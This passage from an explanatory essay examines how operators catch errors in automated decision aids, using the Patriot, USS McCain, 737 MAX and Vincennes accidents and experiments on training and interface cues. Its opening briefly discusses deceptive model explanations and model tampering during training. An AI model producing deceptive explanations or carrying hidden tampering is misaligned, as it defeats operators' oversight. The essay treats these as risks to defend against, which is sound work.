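Judging the quality of the argument is a poor defence, because a deceptive explanation can be well argued. The operator does better to split the explanation into claims and check each against something the model did not write. If the software says that the truck has six wheels and left an ammunition depot at dawn, the soldier can count the wheels. Checking the claim about the depot requires a record of the truck's route, and the soldier should give that claim no weight until someone produces one. An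 opponent or an unreliable model can produce unverifiable claims much faster than a soldier can check them.

### What has to be secure before the operator looks

The most reliable protection against edited scans is applied before anyone reads them. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner attach a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if someone changes the file. The standard format for medical images already supported these signatures in 2019, but the researchers had not seen a hospital use them. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its customers did not encrypt scans on their internal networks because it was "not common practice". In 2026, RSNA still listed signing scans at capture among the recommended solutions.

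A signature can show that someone has altered a scan even when the tumour's removal left no visible trace, which the warned radiologists could not do. However, the viewing software has to check the signature, and somebody has to decide what happens when the check fails. Similarly, an organisation can compare an installed model with the version it approved, which would expose a later substitution. That comparison would miss tampering during training, before anyone approved the model.

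Signatures also can't establish that the scene is genuine. A drone's camera would correctly sign its video of a wooden HIMARS, just as an aircraft's computer could correctly sign a position calculated from false satellite signals. The operator is hardest to replace in judging whether the scene is real. A radiologist can repeat a scan or compare it with the last one, and a pilot can ask a controller for the aircraft's position. To check, the soldier needs another sensor or a unit close enough to look, and permission to hold the strike until the answer comes back. A soldier with 72 seconds and a single video feed may rightly suspect a decoy but have no way to confirm it.

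## From noticing a fault to stopping it: Patriot, USS John S. McCain and the 737 MAX

A soldier who suspects a decoy may still be unable to stop a strike on it. The soldier has to notice that something is wrong, identify what it is, know which action will stop the strike, and have the time and authority to take that action.

A test that counts rejected recommendations mainly covers noticing and identifying. Suppose that an operator succeeds at each of the five steps nine times in ten, given success at the steps before it. The chance of stopping a fault is then:

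0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A single weak step limits the whole sequence. An operator who performs every other step perfectly but knows how to use the override for only one fault in ten stops 10% of faults.

A soldier can usually override a decision aid simply by withholding approval. The accidents below also involve other kinds of machines, including a missile battery that could fire by itself and a steering console that made no recommendations. They are still the best record of what happens between noticing a fault and stopping it, because investigators reconstructed what the crews saw, what they did and what they had learned beforehand.

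### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

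The Patriot crew had noticed the track at once, but had little chance of identifying it as a false alarm. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the surrounding air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

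The British board of inquiry considered the crew fully trained. But their training had focused on generic threats, not on the threats in Iraq or on identifying false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board listed training and firing doctrine among eight groups of contributing factors.

The board said the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The Army psychologist John Hawley, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), says they had less than ten seconds. With a minute, the crew might have had time to radio the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could do little except believe the symbol or ignore it.

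After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18. Radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18.

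The officer either did not know that the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. Standby meant that a person again had to act before the system could fire, but one familiar order was enough. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer did not stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew probably never knew that they had fired at an aircraft.

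Patriot's errors were rare relative to the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But those two made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

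### Drills and unexamined trust

The general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how crews had developed what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced this trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army overconfident. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information did not reach the training courses.

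Crews practised fixed sequences of actions, and the Army judged them ready once they could perform them. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the "rote drills". Hawley argues that such drills made the operators brittle in the same way as the software, because both could handle little beyond the situations that someone had foreseen. A crew that performs a drill quickly has shown that it can operate Patriot when the system is right. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

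Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also reached his central conclusion, that the operators had learned to trust the software.

The Army tested the remedy only in part. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the courses and taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but they did not make the courses much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of upgraded software, crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were "all-too-frequent". The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, later found that Patriot's complexity still exceeded its operators' capabilities and training.

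Small additions to a course were not enough, but these results do not show whether a much better course would work. Hawley is doubtful, and writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system, since they must stay attentive for long periods when nothing happens.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. The units launched nothing more in that campaign. The restriction prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, and Hawley considers it luck that no more of them arrived.

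### An hour's instruction on the McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. Its captain, Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed at the next console. While transferring speed control, somebody unintentionally transferred steering control to that console as well. The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no effect and called out a loss of steering. Three minutes and 19 seconds later, the ship hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died.

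The helmsman noticed the problem promptly, but the bridge crew misidentified it. The steering worked throughout, but from a different console. Miller, Rose and colleagues, in an investigation for ProPublica, report that a small box of green text on each screen named the station in control. The transfer had also separated the controls for the two propellers, adding to the confusion. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor slowed only the left propeller. The McCain swung left towards the tanker while an instrument showed its rudders pointing straight ahead.

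Pressing an emergency button would have returned steering control to the crew and probably prevented the collision, according to the investigators' findings reproduced by the boating magazine PassageMaker. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reported that the crew could have avoided the tanker as late as half a minute before impact. They had the authority to press the button and more than three minutes to do it, but they had not correctly diagnosed the problem and lacked practice with the override.

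Chief Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training the helmsmen, had received about an hour's tutorial on the console and then relied on technical manuals, according to USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018). He asked for technicians to come and help, but none came. The helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times. The sailor who took over speed control and the supervisor beside him had both come from a ship without this console. The U.S. Navy acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency.

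The helmsman told ProPublica that he felt confident controlling the ship's speed and heading but didn't understand many of the functions on the screen. He might well have passed a test of ordinary steering.

False alarms also contributed. The navigation system had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them for steering problems that were quickly fixed. Sanchez no longer trusted its automated functions in crowded waters, so he used a backup mode that he considered more direct. In the normal mode, sailors at both consoles had to confirm a transfer of steering, but in the backup mode one console could take control alone. His distrust was reasonable, but using the backup mode removed the safeguard he soon needed, and the Navy had not clearly explained that risk to its crews.

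The Navy's report attributed the collision mainly to complacency, overconfidence and a failure to follow procedures, with poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor, according to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) instead gave the probable cause as the Navy's failure to oversee the ship effectively. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely and that several crew members were acutely fatigued.

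Sanchez and Butler both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy continued to deny that the navigation system had played a major role, but it decided to install physical throttles and simpler screens.

### A function the pilots had not heard of

The McCain's crew could at least have learned about the override from better instruction, but Boeing 737 MAX pilots could not have learned about MCAS, the function that caused two crashes, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

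Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could convert to the MAX with a computer-based course that took as little as two hours. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the course short. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of up to $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail and landed safely. They did not fully report what had happened. On the aircraft's next flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not switch off the motor. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

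Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault as a runaway tail motor, which had a standard procedure, and start responding within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The US safety board later found that Boeing's tests had reproduced the tail's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. In the real flights, that failure also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to identify several apparent problems at once instead of the single problem presented in the tests.

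After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded airlines of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same fault and did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand-operated wheel. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Knowing about the override was not enough, because it worked easily only if the crew used it early and controlled their speed.

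The investigators disagreed about how much blame the crew deserved. The Ethiopian report focused on MCAS. The US safety board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report had neglected the crew's performance. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the earlier crash, covering design, certification, maintenance and the crew.

In November 2020, the US regulator allowed the MAX to fly again after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event. The regulator also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft. Because the software changes and the training requirement were introduced together, we cannot tell from the MAX's later record how much the training contributed.

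### When the machine had the right data

In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues, whose West Point experiment gave cadets wrong advice, present this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected its output.

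Ding (2024) gives a narrower account in *Machine Failing*. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including an altitude that showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. If Aegis showed the correct altitude but did not correctly identify the aircraft, the crew misread a display rather than rejecting a recommendation.

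The cause of the misreading is still disputed. Early investigators suggested that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit. Later analysts placed more weight on information overload and poor displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads. They may also have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

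Aegis may instead have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. An operator who asked for the old number would then have received the Navy aircraft's altitude, correctly reported. In that case, nobody overrode the machine, and trusting its numbers more would not have helped.

The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. That was long enough to ask another question, but only if something made them doubt the answer they had. Earlier tests had not prepared them well for this. Government auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could often work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats.

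### Whether longer training would have prevented this

These accidents may seem to have little to do with onboarding, since Ding argues that the decisive mistakes in the military cases came years earlier, when officials and contractors designed the software and heard from operators only once it was nearly complete. An Aegis engineer recalls arguing unsuccessfully for a display showing whether aircraft were climbing or descending. The Navy modernised the McCain's console without consulting its own human-factors specialists. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the batteries' radars so often locked on to friendly aircraft. Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot crews could have done much better with so little time and information.

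The table shows where each crew got stuck and which changes might have helped. The last two columns are judgements, since nobody can rerun the accidents to test them.

| Accident | Where the crew got stuck | Training that might have helped | Other changes that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Identifying a false alarm | Practice with false alarms | Narrower missile criteria and working communications |
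| F/A-18 | Knowing what "ready" would do | Practice in the mode they were using | A separate command to fire |
| McCain | Finding out which console had the steering | Practice in transferring control and using the override | A prominent display of who was steering |
| Lion Air | Identifying the cause among several warnings | Knowledge of MCAS and practice in a simulator | A second sensor and a limit on repeated activation |
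| Ethiopian Airlines | Regaining control after using the override | Simulator practice at high speed | The same changes to MCAS |
| Vincennes | Telling a climb from a descent | Realistic practice under pressure | A climb and descent indicator |

The design changes look more dependable than training. A second sensor protects every crew, including the tired and the newly trained, and its protection doesn't depend on what they remember six months later. Training also has a poor record as a substitute for design changes. Hawley found that Patriot's testers often classified problems between operators and software as training issues to fix later, and that most of these were never addressed. An organisation that promises more training may therefore be postponing a repair to the system.

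Training can't cover what the manufacturer conceals or the simulator can't reproduce. After the second MAX crash, Boeing acknowledged that its simulator software had not correctly represented some flight conditions. A longer course in those simulators might have misled pilots about how hard the hand-operated wheel was to turn.

Training still matters despite this objection. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready needed to know one fact about the mode the batteries were in, and the McCain's crew needed to know about one button. An eight-hour course could cover either. Recalling it under pressure takes practice, but perhaps only a few more hours. In these two cases, the content of the training probably mattered more than its length. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed something harder to teach, the judgement to doubt a symbol that might have represented a missile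 about to kill them.

Repairs also take time. In 2019, the Navy expected to need seven years to fit the improved controls to its destroyers, and until then, sailors had to steer with the old consoles. Designers will miss some faults too, as they did in every case here.

Accidents are also a biased sample, because investigators study crews who failed, and there is often little record of crews who caught the same fault. The Lion Air crew who landed safely are well known only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight. These cases can therefore show how intervention fails, but not how often trained people succeed.

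Ding's evidence for the alternative is also thin. Besides the three accidents, he describes flight-planning software from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. The case is a good argument for keeping developers and operators in contact, but it covers one operation lasting 17 days, and Ding notes that an error there would have had milder consequences than in the other cases.

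### Targeting speed in 2026

A Patriot crew has to decide before an incoming missile arrives, but commanders often set the deadline for a planned strike. The target can also limit how long a soldier can wait if it is a truck that may drive away rather than a building. If a team of 20 split the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per target, close to the minute that the British board estimated the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado.

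Faster software could in principle give operators more time to check targets. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reported that one unit using Maven in an exercise took minutes instead of hours to engage a target after detecting it. Suppose a team used to spend 110 minutes finding and preparing a target and ten minutes checking it. If the software cuts the 110 minutes to five, the team can double its checking time and still finish in 25 minutes instead of 120. If commanders instead use all the time saved to strike more targets, each check still lasts ten minutes or less, and the team has to do many more of them.

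Kahn and colleagues write that US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, giving commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get. They describe such aids as a key part of how the US attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Those figures show how fast the campaign moved, but not how long anyone spent checking each target.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The accidents support that warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire and followed their rules, but they could not tell that what their screen showed as a missile was an aircraft. Their approval would have provided control only if they had had a realistic chance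 of discovering the error.

The debate also concerns a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, earlier in 2026, which Military Times has connected with the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. Neither that connection nor Maven's wide use in the war shows that Maven proposed the school as a target or mislabelled the building. A human analyst or an old target list could equally have caused the mistake. To link the strike to a decision aid, or to use it as evidence of how well operators control AI, investigators would have to establish who or what selected the building, what the operators could see, and what they checked before approving the strike.

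## Training and interface changes that raise the catch rate

An organisation can influence what operators check before approving a target by changing how they practise and what the interface requires them to do. Few experiments on such changes measured false rejections as well as the catch rate, so some of the reported gains may reflect operators becoming more suspicious rather than judging better.

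### Warnings and first-hand errors

Most courses tell trainees that the aid can be wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether it helps to let trainees experience errors as well. In the study, 23 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check it by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

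All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, with a warning that it could fail. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for one group. For the other group, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each practice unit so that the students knew about the misses.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it failed.

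| Failure in the test | Students who had only the warning | Students who had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% did not notice in time | 18% did not notice in time |
| Second missed alarm | 22% did not notice in time | 18% did not notice in time |
| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% followed it | about 74% followed it |

The percentages for the first missed alarm are consistent with eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But the students' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Even while the aid was working well, those who had experienced misses looked up more information between alarms (19 clicks a minute compared with 14).

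By the second missed alarm the groups hardly differed, apparently because the others had learned the same lesson from the first one. Much of the benefit of this training is that operators get their first lesson in a classroom. A soldier's first lesson might otherwise be a strike on a school bus, and the soldier may never discover the mistake.

Students who had learned to watch for missed alarms still followed a wrong diagnosis as often as the others. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people experienced wrong diagnoses during training instead. These people checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms.

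A larger experiment found that seeing an aid fail once at the start can make people less likely to follow its wrong diagnoses for the rest of the session. In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* reported on 88 students who were warned that the same kind of aid was imperfect. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed it, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Among those who worked the full two hours, the students with the early failure checked 97% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer to do so.

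Even without an early failure, 20% of students in the 2010 experiment followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the 2008 experiment. The experiments differed in several ways, most notably that students in 2010 could take part only if they had passed a test of finding faults without the aid.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. A course that taught only which displays to open would not have helped them.

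In these two experiments, training and test took place on the same day, but a later experiment left a week between them. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. They then met both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults relied far too heavily on the aid when it misdiagnosed one. Training also gave the groups different levels of trust in the aid, but the difference disappeared during the test.

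Warnings can help. In an experiment where people used software to choose job applicants, those given information about the system's errors checked its output more, while reminding people of their responsibility did not have this effect. But all the Berlin students were given a warning, and most of those who received only the warning missed the first silent alarm.

Practising with mislabelled trucks would probably not help the soldier much in spotting a launcher that Maven leaves unmarked. The course would need examples of both errors, and probably of snow and decoys too. Bahner and colleagues did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we don't know how much more suspicious the students became as they checked more.

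### Emergencies that pilots expect

Airlines have trained people for rare failures longer than almost anyone, but much of that training is predictable. In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three abnormal events that they had to practise regularly. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the events came as they did in training, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. In training, an examiner had usually announced what was about to happen, so the pilots had practised responding to the events but had little practice recognising them.

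Other simulator studies had similar results. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, had 20 pilots recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when surprised. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the procedure in a surprise stall, even though they had been briefed on it. Fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

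Less predictable practice can help a lot. In a Dutch experiment published in 2018, 20 airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft with a failed engine or a faulty rudder, which make it hard to fly straight. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and practised each failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and their runs mixed the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side affected. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

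The main test combined the problems in a new way, with one engine losing power after the take-off run began and the rudder weakening later in the flight. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the others in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

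During practice, the group with varied runs had taken longer to identify the failures. An instructor who judged the two courses by speed in practice would therefore have chosen the course without varied runs, after which most pilots failed to land. Similarly, a trial with a good aid favours operators who check less.

The experiment also included a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed display that read too low, and the groups did not differ significantly in that test. So varied practice seems to have given pilots a better understanding of one family of problems, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The experiment was small, and it tested pilots too soon after the practice to show how long the advantage lasts.

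An Army instructor could apply this without adding training time by mixing desert, snow, decoys and correct recommendations in an unannounced order. Soldiers who see a decoy session on the timetable already know to look for decoys, which is the hardest part of the answer.

### Teaching where a model fails

Varied practice works best when somebody knows which cases to include, and medical staff ask for this knowledge too. In 2019, Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI aid for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual answers, the pathologists wanted the kind of information they would want about a new colleague, including the aid's known strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it for, and whether it tended to be strict or lenient with borderline cases. Interviews can't show whether this information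 would have improved their decisions.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have developed a way to choose what to teach people who use an AI aid. Their 2022 version selected a small set of examples, on the assumption that people judge a new case by the most similar one they remember. Online workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better at answering questions with the aid. Some workers didn't draw the right lessons, so the 2023 version added written descriptions.

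The method begins with a set of cases for which the right answers are known. For each case it needs the aid's answer, how well people do alone, and an estimate of how much they currently rely on the aid. Software turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for a neighbourhood of cases in which a simple rule, "use the aid" or "ignore the aid", would prevent the most mistakes:

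gain = mistakes with people's present reliance − mistakes with the new rule

Suppose that soldiers rely on the aid everywhere and that the practice set contains 40 images from each of three conditions.

| Condition | Aid correct | Soldiers correct alone | Gain from ignoring the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 38 | 32 | −6 |
| Snow | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Fog | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The aid performs worst in fog, but the soldiers do just as badly there, so a rule about fog would change nothing. The method instead selects a rule about snow, where the soldiers' reliance on the aid does the most harm. It then searches for the next most useful rule, treating the snow rule as already learned. Limits on the size and consistency of each neighbourhood keep it from producing rules about two or three odd images.

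Next, a language model writes a description of the neighbourhood, such as "vehicles in snow". The software looks for cases outside the neighbourhood that match this description and cases inside that don't. The language model uses these cases to revise the description, which might become "vehicles partly covered by snow".

In the teaching stage, a person answers a case from each neighbourhood with the aid's help and learns whether the answer was right. They then see the description, similar cases and the aid's record on them.

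Mozannar and colleagues tested the 2023 method on two tasks. The training raised people's accuracy in judging whether blurred street images contained a traffic light by about 5% without slowing them down. It did not clearly help people answer multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT's explanations already gave them some idea of when to trust it. People who received no training and only saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each case did worse and took longer.

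The same year, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of where an AI performed badly. They tested 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways, by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. A general warning lacks the second effect, whereas a soldier who knows that the AI performs badly in snow has no reason to reject its good labels in the desert.

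This kind of teaching can cover only known weaknesses. If nobody has collected images of snow, no search will find the model's problem with it, and an enemy can build a decoy that resembles none of the teaching examples. The lessons also go out of date. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that updating a model to a more accurate version can make the person and model less accurate as a team, because the new version makes mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. If a Maven update fixed the snow problem, a soldier with the old training would keep rejecting labels that had become reliable.

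A general course in AI would not need updating as often, but its benefits are harder to demonstrate. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied two groups of 13 trainees in a US Navy robotics programme. The course included practice in identifying when an AI system fails, for instance because its training images came from a different environment. The trainees improved on practical tasks but not on general tests of AI knowledge. Scores on a test made of naval scenarios matched performance on the other practical tasks much more closely than the general test scores did. The groups were too small for the results to be conclusive, but a commander should not take a good score on a general AI quiz as evidence that someone can catch an aid's mistakes.

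### Answering first, or waiting

An interface can also make people think before they accept advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One asked for the person's own answer first, one made them wait for the AI's advice, and one showed the advice only on request. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might well remove the most protective one. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

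Some of this protection may come from resistance to all advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI aid. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. In signal detection terms, the lower agreement looks more like a change in criterion than a gain in sensitivity. When these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make the readings take longer, contrary to a common objection to the design.

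Answering before seeing the advice can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, cites research on earlier diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all when they saw them afterwards.

The right order depends on which mistake is worse and how good the operator's first answer is likely to be. An imagery analyst's first answer is worth protecting from the aid's influence, but a recruit may be guessing, and writing the guess down could make the recruit defend it.

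Maven poses another problem because the box that marks a vehicle also shows the soldier where to look. Its designers could keep the box but hide the system's label until the soldier has chosen a label. That would reduce anchoring on the word "launcher", but it would not help the soldier spot vehicles without a box.

Pilots have a comparable technique for stopping themselves from reacting too fast. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about the "Reset Method", which they use on real flights to recover after a shock. Researchers had previously tested such methods only in simulators. The survey records what pilots think of the method, but not how well they fly after using it.

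### A second opinion from other models

An interface can also flag the cases where operators should slow down. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

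All the physicians saw the recommendations, and half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence that the recommendation was right, and the average determined the light's colour. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

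Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of 44 physicians, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

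The score averages flawed and sound cases together, so it is not a catch rate. If the cues did not change scores on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If they also lowered scores on the sound cases by making physicians doubt good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger. The same physicians saw both the traffic light and the accuracy figure, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

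The harder question is what happens when the light is wrong too. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters and also the model that physicians were consulting. Suppose its usual accuracy is 80% and it is completely confident in a wrong recommendation. The other two models must then average less than 70% for the light to turn red:

(100 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 80

The errors in the trial were probably easier for the raters to catch than real ones would be. The researchers had inserted them, so GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to accept them. But when GPT-5.1 makes a mistake itself, it may well repeat it when rating the answer. The other two models have probably learned from much of the same medical literature and could miss the same mistakes.

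A light that fails to turn red can be worse than none. Suppose that physicians without the cue catch 50% of errors. With the cue, they catch 80% of the errors marked red and only 30% of the rest, because the missing red light reassures them. If the light marks a share h of the errors, their catch rate is:

0.80h + 0.30(1 − h) = 0.30 + 0.50h

The catch rate rises to 65% at h = 0.70 and falls to 40% at h = 0.20. Below h = 0.40, the physicians would do better without the light. These numbers are invented, but airport screening provides a real example of the danger. Screeners missed more knives in X-ray images when the software marked something elsewhere in the image than when it did not.

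Qazi and colleagues could measure the effect directly by adding cases where the recommendation is wrong and the light is green or orange. Until someone does, a hospital that adopts such a light should replace the aid's own model as a rater with a different model, and check the light against errors the aid made by itself.

### Practice without the aid

These methods mostly assume that operators can judge a case themselves once something prompts them to examine it. The Berlin students had hours of practice in finding faults by hand, and the pilots had years of flying. None of these experiments shows how exposure to errors affects people who have never been able to do the task alone. It might only make them more suspicious, since they would know that some labels are wrong but not which ones.

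Even experienced people may lose this ability. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to look for polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

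Many newspapers reported this as proof that AI makes doctors worse. Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that three months is a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully, with or without AI.

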